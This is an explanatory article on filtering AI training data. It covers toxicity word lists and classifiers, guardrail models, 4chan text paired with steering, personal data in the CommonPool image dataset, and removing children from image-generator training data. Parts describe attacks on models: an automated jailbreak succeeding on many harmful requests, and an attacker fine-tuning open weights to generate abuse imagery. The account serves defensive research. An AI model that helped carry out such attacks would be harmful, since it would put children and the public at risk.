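Later datasets depend less on single words. Many builders remove pages by web address, as Hugging Face did for FineWeb, a large web dataset it released in 2024. An address list can remove an entire pornography site while keeping a health service's page about sex. It is much less useful for a general forum where one thread in a thousand is vile, because the builder must either drop the whole forum or keep the thread.

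C4's word list is still in use, however. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) describe how they filtered the training data for a small German language model. They first removed addresses that a public blocklist puts in categories such as adult content, malware and fake news. They then applied the German and English versions of C4's word list with a more lenient rule, removing a page only if more than 0.5% of its words were listed. This rule keeps a long article with one swear word, but it would still remove a 400-word sex-education page that used the word "sex" three times.

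Other dataset builders use learned classifiers, such as Dolma's for toxicity, but many newer classifiers score quality rather than harm. Gold and colleagues built a quality classifier using a method from FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb for educational text. They had a language model grade 1.4 million pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a small model to predict those grades, and scored the rest of the data with it. For the main training, they kept pages that scored at least 2. More than half of the dataset scored below 1. These pages were often advertisements, activity logs or index pages, which Gold and colleagues note are not necessarily harmful.

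Offensive language remains in the FineWeb datasets after filtering. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) indexed the version of FineWeb-2, the multilingual edition, that a Swiss project had filtered for its own language model, and searched it for slurs and curses from a public dictionary. Exact-phrase searches found an average of about 7,600 pages per term for 53 German terms, and about the same for 75 French terms. The true averages may be higher, since the search software stops counting at 10,000 by default.

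The individual hits show why counting words is a poor way to measure harm. The top results for a rude German phrase meaning "shut your face" included a page of jokes and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it. In a sample of FineWeb-Edu, the researchers searched for the claim that vaccines cause autism. One of the top five exact matches presented data supporting the claim, but others reported on court cases or answered the question with "No". A search for "transtrender", an insult for transgender people, returned the website of an investment firm called Transtrend and an essay against using the word.

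Altemir Marinas and colleagues were demonstrating a tool and did not estimate what share of pages is harmful. A random sample is better for that. They cite *Towards Safer Pretraining* by Mendu and colleagues, who developed a taxonomy of harmful content from a million random web pages. A sample of that size is enough to estimate how common hate speech is, but it would probably contain only one or two copies of a passage that appears on one page in a million, whereas a full index can find every copy.

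### Filters compared with human judgment

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues compared four data filters with three guardrail models, which developers use as deployment filters. They ran all seven on sentences from about 103,000 English Common Crawl pages, focusing on sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin.

Two of the data filters were word lists, C4's and Hatebase, which contains mostly racist and misogynist slurs. The other two were classifiers, Dolma's and HateBERT, which was trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The guardrails were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and the academic model MD-Judge, all language models with seven or eight billion parameters.

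The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. If two raters agree on a share *p*ₒ of the cases and would agree on a share *p*ₑ by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed fairly well (κ = 0.60), but Llama Guard agreed much less with either of them (0.34 and 0.30). C4's word list had a kappa of about 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. In other words, these two modern guardrails agreed more closely with an old list of rude words than with Meta's guardrail. The other three data filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail.

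Each guardrail also marked between 3,921 and 10,800 sentences as unsafe among about 257,000 that no data filter had flagged, or roughly 1.5% to 4%. About two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the data filters was built to detect. But MD-Judge alone flagged 2,948 sentences for toxicity or harmful portrayals of groups, which three of the four data filters are meant to detect.

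#### Two annotators and 500 sentences

Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences. Stranisci and colleagues asked them whether each sentence should be removed, rather than whether it was toxic, and what harm could follow from keeping it or removing it. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that the data filters had flagged and 91.3% of those that the guardrails had flagged.

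These figures do not show that data filters are wrong nine times out of ten, because the researchers deliberately chose many hard sentences, on which the systems disagreed. The students could also vote to keep a sentence they found offensive. The panel was narrow, with only two young linguists. They agreed on 85% of the sentences, but their kappa was only 0.46, which implies that they would have agreed on about 72% by chance, because both usually voted to keep.

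Their reasons are more informative than the percentages. The researchers sorted the written answers into categories and set the main ones against each other.

| Subject | Harm of keeping | Answers | Harm of removing | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work | Treats sex workers as goods | 41 | Makes sex workers invisible | 22 |
| Race | Objectifies people by race | 32 | Loses representation of a group | 37 |
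| Politics | Slanted framing | 17 | Loses a political viewpoint | 54 |
| Risk | Invites risky behaviour | 35 | Loses practical information | 76 |
| Hate | Hate speech and discrimination | 14 | Loses first-person testimony | 16 |

The case for keeping text was strongest when it contained practical information. Dolma's classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, and one of the students noted that removing it would deprive people with warts of useful health information. All three guardrails, but none of the data filters, flagged a political sentence accusing the Democrats of using asylum to bring in foreigners. Removing such sentences would make a model less able to represent a view that many people hold.

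The judgments on sex work look less consistent. The researchers would remove an advertisement for webcam performers because it treats the women as goods, but would keep an advertisement for call girls because removing it might leave sex workers unrepresented. The two texts are not very different. If careful readers who weigh both harms can judge them differently, a classifier trained on people's labels will learn some of that inconsistency too.

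#### Which groups the systems flag more often

C4's list flagged 76.8% of the sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. All three guardrails also flagged transgender mentions more often, with rates of 68.3% and 43.6% for Qwen3Guard. Mentions of women drew more flags than mentions of men, at 61.4% against 47.3% for C4's list. Dolma's classifier flagged mentions of these groups at similar rates (20.5% for transgender and 23.0% for cisgender people), so the bias is not inevitable.

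The absolute rates should be interpreted cautiously, because a list that removes 7.6% of whole pages cannot flag half of all ordinary sentences about men. Stranisci and colleagues write that these rates cover only sentences that at least one data filter had already flagged. If so, the four filters' rates for any group should add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to about 77%, so the description of the sample may be incomplete.

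The gaps between groups probably reflect something real, but they do not show how many of the flags were wrong. Pornography sites often label performers by gender and origin, which could explain why C4's list flagged 99.3% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans. The researchers interpret the pattern as the erasure of marginalised people, but establishing that would require checking the flagged sentences separately for each group.

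### How filtering changes a model

A filter can make many mistakes and still be worth using if it produces a better model. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* by training 28 language models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered data. For the toxicity experiments, they started with C4 without its word-list filter. They scored each page from 0 to 1 with Perspective, a Google classifier for abusive comments, and removed pages above a chosen threshold. For comparison, they trained one model on C4 with the original word-list filter and another on data with the *least* toxic pages removed.

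They then measured how often each model produced toxic text, how well it recognised toxic text after fine-tuning, and how well it answered unrelated questions. The table gives percentage changes from the model trained on unfiltered C4.

| Filter | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic pages removed | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
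| Classifier, threshold 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Classifier, threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Classifier, threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| C4's word list | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | not reported |

Filtering worked as intended, with the strictest classifier setting cutting toxic output by half. The drawbacks were small but consistent. One was that the model became worse at recognising toxicity, which matters to anyone who wants to use it as a moderator.

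The word list did better than its reputation suggests. It removed about 21% of the data and cut toxic output by 26%. A classifier set to remove the same amount would have cut toxic output by roughly 32%, judging from the rows above and below that level. On the Pile, a second dataset that Longpre and colleagues tested, the two methods performed about equally. The comparison also favours the classifier, because the researchers used Perspective both to filter the data and to judge the output. Since the word list is not much worse than the classifier at reducing toxic output, the better argument against it is whose writing it removes.

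When Longpre and colleagues removed the pages that a quality classifier scored lowest, question answering improved but toxic output rose by 7% to 11%. This may be because books, which scored high for quality, also contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources. Dataset builders should therefore not assume that a quality filter can replace a toxicity filter.

More recently, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) suggests that the case for quality filters weakens as models grow. Mohri and colleagues trained models on a small sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. With enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters predicted text better when trained on the unfiltered sample. Even adding pages of random letters did little harm to large models. But the study tested filters for language, repetition and quality,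 not safety, and it measured how well models predict text, without any post-training. Its results therefore give no reason to expect that a large model will be unaffected by abuse in its training data.

### Toxic text as a training ingredient

Developers rarely release a model straight after pretraining. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that a model's toxicity should be judged after its developer has tried to reduce it, and that some toxic text in pretraining can help make the final model less toxic.

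Their explanation starts from how a language model represents concepts. Each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing. A model has far more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li and colleagues call a concept's largest overlap with any other its entanglement:

*E*ᵢ = max |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ| over all *j* ≠ *i*,

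where each **v** is a direction of length 1. Developers can steer a model by shifting its activations away from the direction for toxicity as it writes. If that direction has an overlap of 0.8 with the one for, say, informal speech, a shift of 10 units also moves the model 8 units along informal speech. If the overlap is 0.2, the side effect is only 2 units. A model that has seen little toxic text may never have formed a distinct direction for it, so steering it does more collateral damage.

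Li and colleagues first checked this on a toy model with 12 features and only 4 dimensions, so some features had to overlap. When they gave the model more examples of a rare feature, its entanglement fell towards the average of the others. They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on the same amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan text made up between 0% and 25% of each version's training data. Simple classifiers using the model's activations distinguished toxic from harmless text slightly better when the training data included 4chan. The average gain was about one percentage point, but the best parts of the network, which steering uses, improved more.

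The next table compares the model trained on C4 alone with the one trained on data containing 10% 4chan text. ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts are sets of prompts that tend to draw out toxic replies, which Perspective scored from 0 to 100. The last column measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better in every column.

| Steering | Training data | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Prediction loss |
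|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | C4 only | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| None | 10% 4chan | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Weak | C4 only | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Weak | 10% 4chan | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium | C4 only | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Medium | 10% 4chan | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong | C4 only | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| Strong | 10% 4chan | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

At each steering strength, the model that had seen 4chan was less toxic than the C4 model, but steering did more damage to its ability to predict text. It is therefore fairer to compare models with similar losses, such as the 4chan model under medium steering (2.85) and the C4 model under strong steering (2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Under weak steering, however, the 4chan model does well on both tests.

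The evidence is stronger for a more common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model further on pairs of better and worse answers. After DPO, the C4 model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on RealToxicityPrompts, while the 4chan model scored 27.5 and 13.0 with almost the same prediction loss. The benefit was much smaller with ordinary fine-tuning on good answers. Li and colleagues also found that the benefit under steering peaked at about 10% 4chan text, but they warn that this figure applies to their small models and that others should find their own.

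Both models were still vulnerable to attack after steering. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests against the C4 model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. The difference of 15 requests could be due to chance.

Developers can also label toxic text instead of removing it, so that the model can still learn about it. In earlier work, Prabhumoye and colleagues marked each training passage as toxic or non-toxic, then asked the trained model for non-toxic text. When Li and colleagues tested this method for comparison, it cut the ToxiGen score to 19.0 but left the RealToxicityPrompts score almost unchanged at 30.1. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) combines harmfulness tags with other changes to the training data, including synthetic text that puts unsafe material in context, examples of refusals, and moral education.

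Li's results are consistent with those of Longpre and colleagues. Without steering, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the C4 model on both tests, as Longpre's experiments would predict. The disagreement is about which version of the model people will use. The company behind a hosted model can steer every reply, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave the steering out, and would then have the model that scored 46.1 instead of 31.2. The effects of DPO stay in the downloaded weights, but further fine-tuning can undo them, as with other post-training safeguards. Li and colleagues did not fine-tune their detoxified models to test whether the 4chan versions would regain more toxicity than the C4 ones.

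## CommonPool: personal data left after automated removal

A scanned passport contains no slurs or nudity, so the filters for C4 and LAION-5B would let it through. The makers of CommonPool, a public dataset of links to 12.8 billion image-text pairs, also used software to blur people's faces for privacy. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined 0.1% of the dataset and found passports, credit cards and job applications. They also estimated that the blurring had missed the faces in at least 100 million images.

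### How the makers built and blurred the pool

In *DataComp*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) describe CommonPool as raw material for a competition in which each entrant picks a subset, trains a standard model on it and compares the results. The team extracted 88 billion pairs of image URLs and alt-text from Common Crawl archives from 2014 to 2022, tried to download about 40 billion of the images and obtained 16.8 billion. Classifiers for sexual images and abusive captions removed about 19% of these. The team then removed near-copies of test images and kept a random 12.8 billion of the rest. By 2025, users had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times.

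To protect privacy, the download script blurs a rectangle around each face found by a detector called SCRFD, but users can switch the blurring off. The dataset includes the locations of these rectangles, which can also help someone collect the faces.

Gadre and colleagues tested the detector on 3,293 images. It found all the clearly visible faces in 90.5% of the images that had any, compared with 93.75% for Amazon's commercial detector, Rekognition. Its precision was only 75.9%, but blurring a few things that are not faces does little harm. Blurring hardly affected the trained models. In one comparison, accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, fell from 28.7% to 28.2%. The team warns that blurring may do more harm to image generators, which have to draw faces.

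The makers did nothing similar for text. According to Hong and colleagues, they ran no tool to find e-mail addresses or identity numbers.

### What the audit found

In April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 12.8 million entries, or 0.1% of CommonPool, with the default settings. About 21% of the links no longer worked. The researchers used one program to read text inside the pictures and another, Microsoft's Presidio, to flag possible personal data in that text and in the captions. They added keyword searches, then checked the flagged items by hand and counted only those they could confirm. They must have missed a good deal of personal data, because they searched mainly in English and their text reader recovered only 68% of the words in a test on 100 images.

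The researchers found credit cards with names and security codes, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and US social security numbers. They give these as examples and do not count them. Like LAION-5B, CommonPool also contained photographs of children. One showed a child unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and medical condition in the caption.

The researchers searched for job applications by keyword and found 3,770 possible matches, of which 805 were legible CVs or cover letters that were not obviously fake. They then looked for each applicant online and counted a document only if a LinkedIn profile, news report or similar page with the same name matched it on at least three details, such as job title, city and year of graduation. That left 168 documents. Of these, 112 gave a physical address, and some listed the applicant's religion, disability or criminal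 record. Others included contact details for referees, who may not have known that the document was online.

Another 142 entries linked a full name to a race, religion or sexual orientation. Of these, 139 showed a face, but SCRFD had detected faces in only 119 of them. Even perfect face blurring would have done little to protect these people, because the captions name them.

Some of the personal data was in the image files' metadata. Cameras can record where a picture was taken, and about 102,000 images in the sample had a location tag. The download tool had garbled these tags, so the researchers extracted them again for 5,000 images and found exact coordinates in 28.6%. At that rate, about 29 million images in the whole pool would reveal where they were taken. This ought to be the easiest personal data to remove, since a program can delete the labelled fields that hold it without analyzing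 the picture.

### From 854 images to 100 million

To estimate how many faces the blurring had missed, Hong and colleagues ran Rekognition on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them it found a face where SCRFD had found none. The researchers looked at all 1,445 and saw human faces in 854, drawings in 357 and no face in 234. The rest is arithmetic:

- Share of images missed: 854 / 100,000 = 0.854%
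- Images in the whole pool: 0.00854 × 12.8 billion ≈ 109 million
- Standard error: √(0.00854 × 0.99146 / 100,000) × 12.8 billion ≈ 3.7 million
- Range: 109 million ± 2.5 × 3.7 million ≈ 100 million to 119 million

A 95% range normally extends 1.96 standard errors each way. Hong and colleagues widened theirs to allow for making several estimates at once, and using about 2.5 standard errors reproduces their published figures. The sample is a thousandth of the pool, so the 168 job application documents in it give an estimate of 168,000 in the whole pool, with a range of 136,000 to 200,000.

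These ranges account only for sampling error. The face count leaves out images whose faces both detectors missed and images where SCRFD found some faces but not all. However, about a fifth of the links were dead. If the 100,000 images all came from working links, someone who downloaded the pool in 2025 would have received about 86 million images with missed faces. Most of the faces also covered less than 400 square pixels, or about 20 by 20, and would be hard to recognise. The more worrying cases are rarer, with 52 of the 854 images having a name attached and 48 clearly showing a child under 13. At the same rates, the pool would contain 6.7 million and 6.1 million such images, respectively.

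A large total was predictable from the makers' own test. Rekognition found faces in about 19% of the sampled images, which would be 2.4 billion images in the pool. If SCRFD misses a clearly visible face in 9.5% of those, about 230 million images are not fully blurred. The audit's figure is lower partly because it counts only images in which SCRFD found no face at all.

Gadre and colleagues shrank each image to 224 pixels on a side to reduce computation before running the face detector. This may explain why the detector missed so many small faces.

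### Personal data without a fixed form

Presidio's flags show that simple patterns can detect only a small part of the personal data. The table gives selected counts of these flags from the 12.8 million sampled entries. The flags are unconfirmed, and many are false alarms because Presidio mistook random strings of digits for account numbers.

| Type of data | Flags in captions | Flags in text inside images |
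|---|---|---|
| Name | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| Address | 370,000 | 1.4 million |
| E-mail address | 16,000 | 3,000 |
| Medical | 8,900 | 8,200 |
| Government ID | 4,100 | 2,800 |
| Financial ID | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| IP address | 494 | 22 |

Patterns like Dolma's can find most e-mail and IP addresses but not names, faces or details about people's lives. In the table, names outnumber e-mail addresses by about 240 to one. Software has to infer names from the surrounding words, and Hong and colleagues had to discard "Peter Pan", "George Washington" and a number of clothing brands from the results by hand.

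Even a detector that found every name and number would still need a rule for which ones to remove. A reader can usually recognise pornography from the picture and often tell from the page whether a slur is meant as an insult, but the same piece of personal data can be harmless or harmful depending on whose it is and where it appeared. A home address is unremarkable in a planning notice but threatening in a forum thread about a judge. Some US states publish birth certificates, and most of those in the sample belonged to celebrities. Deleting every name would remove much of what a model could learn about politics, sport and history. In the sample alone, about 113,000 entries mention a well-known living person.

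The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. One entry in the sample shows a high-school student at a queer event, captioned with the student's name. The student had given an interview and supplied the photograph for a news article. A filter that receives only the picture and caption has no information about what the student agreed to.

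Details that are harmless on their own can also identify someone when combined. The researchers confirmed the job applications this way, by matching a name and three ordinary facts.

### Memorisation and duplicates

Personal data in a training set matters more if the model can repeat it. Models tend to reproduce passages from their training text, which is called memorisation. Image generators can also reproduce their training data, and researchers have recovered more than a thousand training images from them.

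A model is much more likely to reproduce personal data that appears more than once in its training set. Each extra copy of a passage raises the probability the model gives to every token in it, and small increases compound over a long string. If a model gives each token of a ten-token address a probability of 0.5, it will complete the whole address about once in 1,000 attempts. At 0.95 per token, it will do so about 60% of the time. Removing duplicates keeps the probability low for most strings that then appear only once, so the model is little more likely to produce one person's number than any other plausible number.

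CommonPool's makers removed only duplicates with the same address and caption, so the same picture at two addresses stayed in twice. This affects personal documents in particular, because people repost them. Of the 168 confirmed job applications, 20 appeared on more than one image-hosting site. Gadre and colleagues also tried removing near-identical images from the 128-million-pair version of the pool, which left 99.8 million pairs. A model trained on those did slightly better on ImageNet than one trained on the full 128 million (19.5% against 17.6%). Stricter deduplication would therefore not have lowered accuracy in the competition, but the makers left it to users.

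### When removing one person's data exposes another's

Language models can memorise even text that occurs only once in their training data, and the effect depends on what else the data contains. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025, *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*) inserted e-mail addresses from the published Enron corpus into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned language models on the result, mainly GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). They then generated 25,000 passages with each model and counted the addresses that appeared.

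In one experiment, researchers removed every address that the model had output, then fine-tuned the original model again on the rest. The removed addresses no longer appeared, but the new model output others that the first had not. It took four rounds before the same test found none. Removing a random 10% of the addresses also caused new ones to appear.

Two training runs on identical data can differ by chance, so Borkar and colleagues trained five more models with nothing removed. The models with removals revealed more new addresses in every comparison. The newly exposed addresses had already been close to being revealed, since the first model could predict them more easily than those that never appeared.

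Adding data had a larger effect. A model trained on half the addresses revealed 57 of them, and one trained on all of them revealed 283, about five times as many. Some of the increase came from addresses already in the smaller training set. Among the first 10% of addresses, the number revealed rose more than sevenfold as the researchers added the other 90%.

The two results are compatible because having less personal data in the dataset reduces leaks overall, but not everyone whose data remains is safer. A developer who deletes one person's details on request may expose the details of someone else who made no request.

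Some addresses became extractable only later in training, after the model had read other text containing similar names. The researchers found 177 such cases, and when they removed the overlapping text and trained again, all but 10 disappeared. A filter that masks e-mail addresses but leaves the names around them may therefore protect people less than its recall suggests. The researchers studied only small models, fine-tuning and one type of data, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a large model's pretraining.

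### Does "publicly available" mean free to use?

CommonPool's makers had addressed some of the criticism in advance. They acknowledged in their documentation that "it is highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset", and they described the blurring as a way to avoid making such content more accessible. They intended the pool for academic research and did not endorse using it to train deployed models, but they released the table of links under a licence that permits commercial use, so users are not bound by that intention.

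The legal argument for scraping is that the data was already public, and US law gives this some support. California's privacy law exempts information that a business reasonably believes the person made public, or that comes from widely distributed media, and Oregon's law is similar. California's law also applies only to for-profit businesses, so it probably did not cover the academics who built CommonPool.

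Hong and colleagues reply that a crawler cannot have a reasonable belief about anyone's intentions. It collects a leaked document in the same way as a CV that an applicant posted or a copy that someone else reposted. One website, the source of about 0.4% of the pool (some 50 million images), now requires a login. Nobody can tell from the dataset whether it required one when the crawler visited.

The paper argues persuasively that no one can claim the exemption for all of CommonPool, but it goes too far in concluding that the whole pool falls outside it. Of the 22 entries in its sample that link a name to a sexual orientation, eight came from news sites, which are the kind of source the exemption was written for. The law seems to require a separate judgment about each item, which neither side can make for all 12.8 billion.

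European law is stricter because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no general exemption for public data. Anyone who scrapes personal data needs a legal basis. Developers would most likely claim a legitimate interest, which they must weigh against what the people concerned could reasonably expect. Hong and colleagues doubt that this claim would succeed, because most of the pictures they traced went online before 2022, when few people could have foreseen such a use. Legitimate interest is not enough for sensitive data such as health details. The GDPR makes allowances for research but requires safeguards.

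According to Hong and colleagues, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, has made clear that people keep their rights over their data when it appears online. European regulators also applied the GDPR to Clearview AI, an American company that scraped photographs to build a face-recognition database. Clearview has faced multimillion-dollar fines. The precedent does not fit CommonPool exactly, because Clearview set out to identify people and CommonPool's makers tried to prevent identification.

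Erasure is harder to enforce once others have copied a dataset. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, anyone who has published personal data and must erase it also has to take reasonable steps to tell others who are using it. CommonPool's makers cannot know who made the two million downloads. A person who wants to be removed would have to find each developer and ask separately, and Hong and colleagues point out that no system tracks who has used the dataset. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, one of its makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since LAION did not host them. Even if the website takes the picture down, the caption stays in the dataset. For a trained model, the most thorough remedy is to retrain without the person's data, but in Borkar's experiments this exposed other people's addresses.

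### What one developer now removes

In 2026 the AI company Reflection released Beam, an open-weight language model with 501 billion parameters. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicate and near-duplicate text to limit memorisation, filtering out sexual content and scrubbing "sensitive personally identifiable information" from all the pretraining data. Removing near-duplicates cut the English and technical web text from 111 trillion tokens to 53 trillion. The team then repeated the documents it rated most useful, so the model trained on the selected English web text about one and a half times on average. This is far less repetition than the hundreds of copies a popular page can have on the web, but any personal details left in the repeated documents are repeated too.

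The team does not define "sensitive" when describing the scrubbing, or estimate how much personal data the scrubbing caught or missed. Much of Beam's training text comes from scanned PDFs, a format people often use to share CVs and invoices. The team did measure another filter, which removes blank and illegible pages, on those PDFs and reports 98.2% precision and 96.5% recall.

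## Removing children from the training images of image generators

An image generator can draw combinations it has never seen. OpenAI's GLIDE, for example, could draw a hedgehog using a calculator after learning what each looks like. A generator that has seen ordinary photographs of children and legal adult pornography may combine those too. Removing every illegal image from the training data, as LAION tried to do when it repaired LAION-5B, therefore does not remove the ability to make new illegal images. To remove that ability, a developer has to take out something legal, such as all pictures of children, and then test whether the trained model has become much worse at producing abuse images.

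### How many generated images analysts find

IWF, the British hotline that supplied some of LAION's hashes, assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal child abuse material in the first half of 2026, up from 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The 40% in the title is the increase from the twelve-month total to the six-month total. The monthly average nearly tripled, from 376 to about 1,050. Girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender. Most of the children were between 7 and 13, and IWF reports that some were under two.

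These figures cover only still images. In 2025 IWF also assessed 3,443 AI-generated videos and put 65% of them in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other videos, according to Vigilance Security Magazine's *IWF reports sharp rise in AI-generated child sexual abuse material online*. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) notes that AI-generated material is still a fairly small share of what the hotline handles. The counts include only what analysts found, so better searching could explain part of the rise.

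WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a July 2026 press release, gives a far larger number of more than 1.5 million reports of AI-generated abuse material to NCMEC in 2025. Most of those reports were probably Amazon's false alarms about scraped pictures.

### Three earlier filters

OpenAI began with the most drastic option, which was to exclude all people from the training images. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) describes a large model that OpenAI kept private and a smaller one that it released. For the smaller model, the team collected several hundred million images and tried to remove those showing people, violent objects or either of two hate symbols. To detect people, they labelled several thousand images by hand, trained a classifier on them and set its threshold to miss fewer than 1% of the images with people.

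In a check of 1,024 further images, the team found no people the classifier had missed. When a test of *n* items finds nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, here 0.3%. In a dataset of 300 million images, that rate would mean about 900,000 pictures of people. The trained model provides better evidence, since testers who tried to make it draw people never got a recognisable human.

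The model also lost some abilities that nobody had meant to remove. It drew an orange triangle and the recycling symbol less faithfully than a same-size model trained on OpenAI's full dataset, and it was worse at combining unusual ideas. Nichol and colleagues suspect that the smaller dataset caused the poor symbols. The model could still edit existing pictures, and it regained some ability to draw faces when testers paired it with a public model trained on unfiltered data.

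For the next model, DALL·E 2, OpenAI kept people in the data and removed graphic violence and sexual content. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that OpenAI set its classifiers to catch nearly all such images and accepted many false alarms. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images did not break OpenAI's content policy. OpenAI also trained two versions of GLIDE with the same settings, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filtered version generally produced less explicit content when asked for it.

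The filters also changed how the model depicted women. When prompted for a picture of a chief executive, the unfiltered version generated mostly men, and the filtered version almost exclusively men. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexual contexts more often than it did men, and that its classifiers might also be biased. The filters reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, but that of "man" by only 6%.

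OpenAI corrected for this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and gave each image the weight

*w* = *P*(unfiltered | image) / *P*(filtered | image).

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the image gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so it counts four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values. But reweighting cannot bring back the variety of the pictures that the filter removed.

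According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI later loosened its filters for DALL·E 3, which gave it more training data and reduced the bias against generating women. It also relied on later checks, such as refusals by ChatGPT. OpenAI had justified the strict filters for DALL·E 2 by saying that a developer can always train a model on more data later but can hardly make it forget what it has learned. This is an advantage for a hosted model, whose developer controls any further training, but anyone can further train an open-weight model.

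The developers of Stable Diffusion 2, an open-weight model, left out all images, harmless or not, to which LAION's classifier had given a high NSFW score. Researchers later still generated sexually explicit images with the model, according to Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*. Offenders have continued to prefer version 1.5, but it is hard to tell how much of this is due to the filter, because the many ready-made variants of version 1.5 may matter just as much.

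### Security as a game

Removing only children would leave a far more useful generator than removing everyone. Nobody had tested whether it works until Creţu and colleagues did so. Earlier teams had also lacked a clear definition of success, so the researchers borrowed one from cryptography, which often defines security through a game that an attacker tries to win. One round has four steps:

1. The attacker may alter the model first, for example by fine-tuning it.
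2. The attacker chooses a request and the random noise from which the model will build a picture.
3. The model generates the picture.
4. A judge decides whether the picture has every property the attacker wanted.

Those properties can include the apparent age of the child, how realistic the picture is, or a likeness to a particular person. Nobody can test every possible request, so Creţu and colleagues measure how much effort an attacker needs. If *r* is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. They define *Q*α as the smallest *n* for which

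1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ ≥ α.

The paper sets α at 0.95, so *Q* is the number of attempts that gives the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success. When *r* is small, *Q* is close to 3/*r*. The times in the table assume that making and judging each picture takes ten seconds.

| Chance of success per attempt (*r*) | Attempts needed (*Q*) | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 50 seconds |
| 20% | 14 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
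| 1% | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 hours |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 347 days |

A filter that cuts an attacker's success rate from 50% to 1% sounds effective, but it costs the attacker less than an hour. The researchers call a model secure against a given attacker if

*t*₁ + *t*₂*Q*α ≥ *t*max,

where *t*₁ is the time spent altering the model, *t*₂ the time per attempt and *t*max a limit that the developer picks. They give 20 years as an example. At ten seconds per attempt and with no time spent on altering the model, *r* would have to be below about one in 21 million.

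For a hosted model, the developer should aim to make *Q* very large. With an open-weight model, an attacker can alter the weights first, so the developer also needs to make *t*₁ large, ideally as large as the effort of training a model from scratch. Common methods of adapting image generators take less than an hour on rented hardware.

### Finding the children

The team counted any depiction of a person under 18 as a child, including drawings, sculptures and pictures of only part of a body. They tested more than 20 detectors on hand-labelled images from CC3M, a set of web images with cleaned-up captions, and LAION-Face, the LAION-400M images in which software had found a human face. The table gives the detector with the highest recall for each type of input. DeepSeek-V3 is a language model, LLaVA-7B answers questions about pictures, and Rekognition is Amazon's commercial tool.

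| Dataset | Input | Detector | Recall | Harmless images wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | Caption | DeepSeek-V3 | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| CC3M | Image | LLaVA-7B | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| CC3M | Both | LLaVA-7B and a word list | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |
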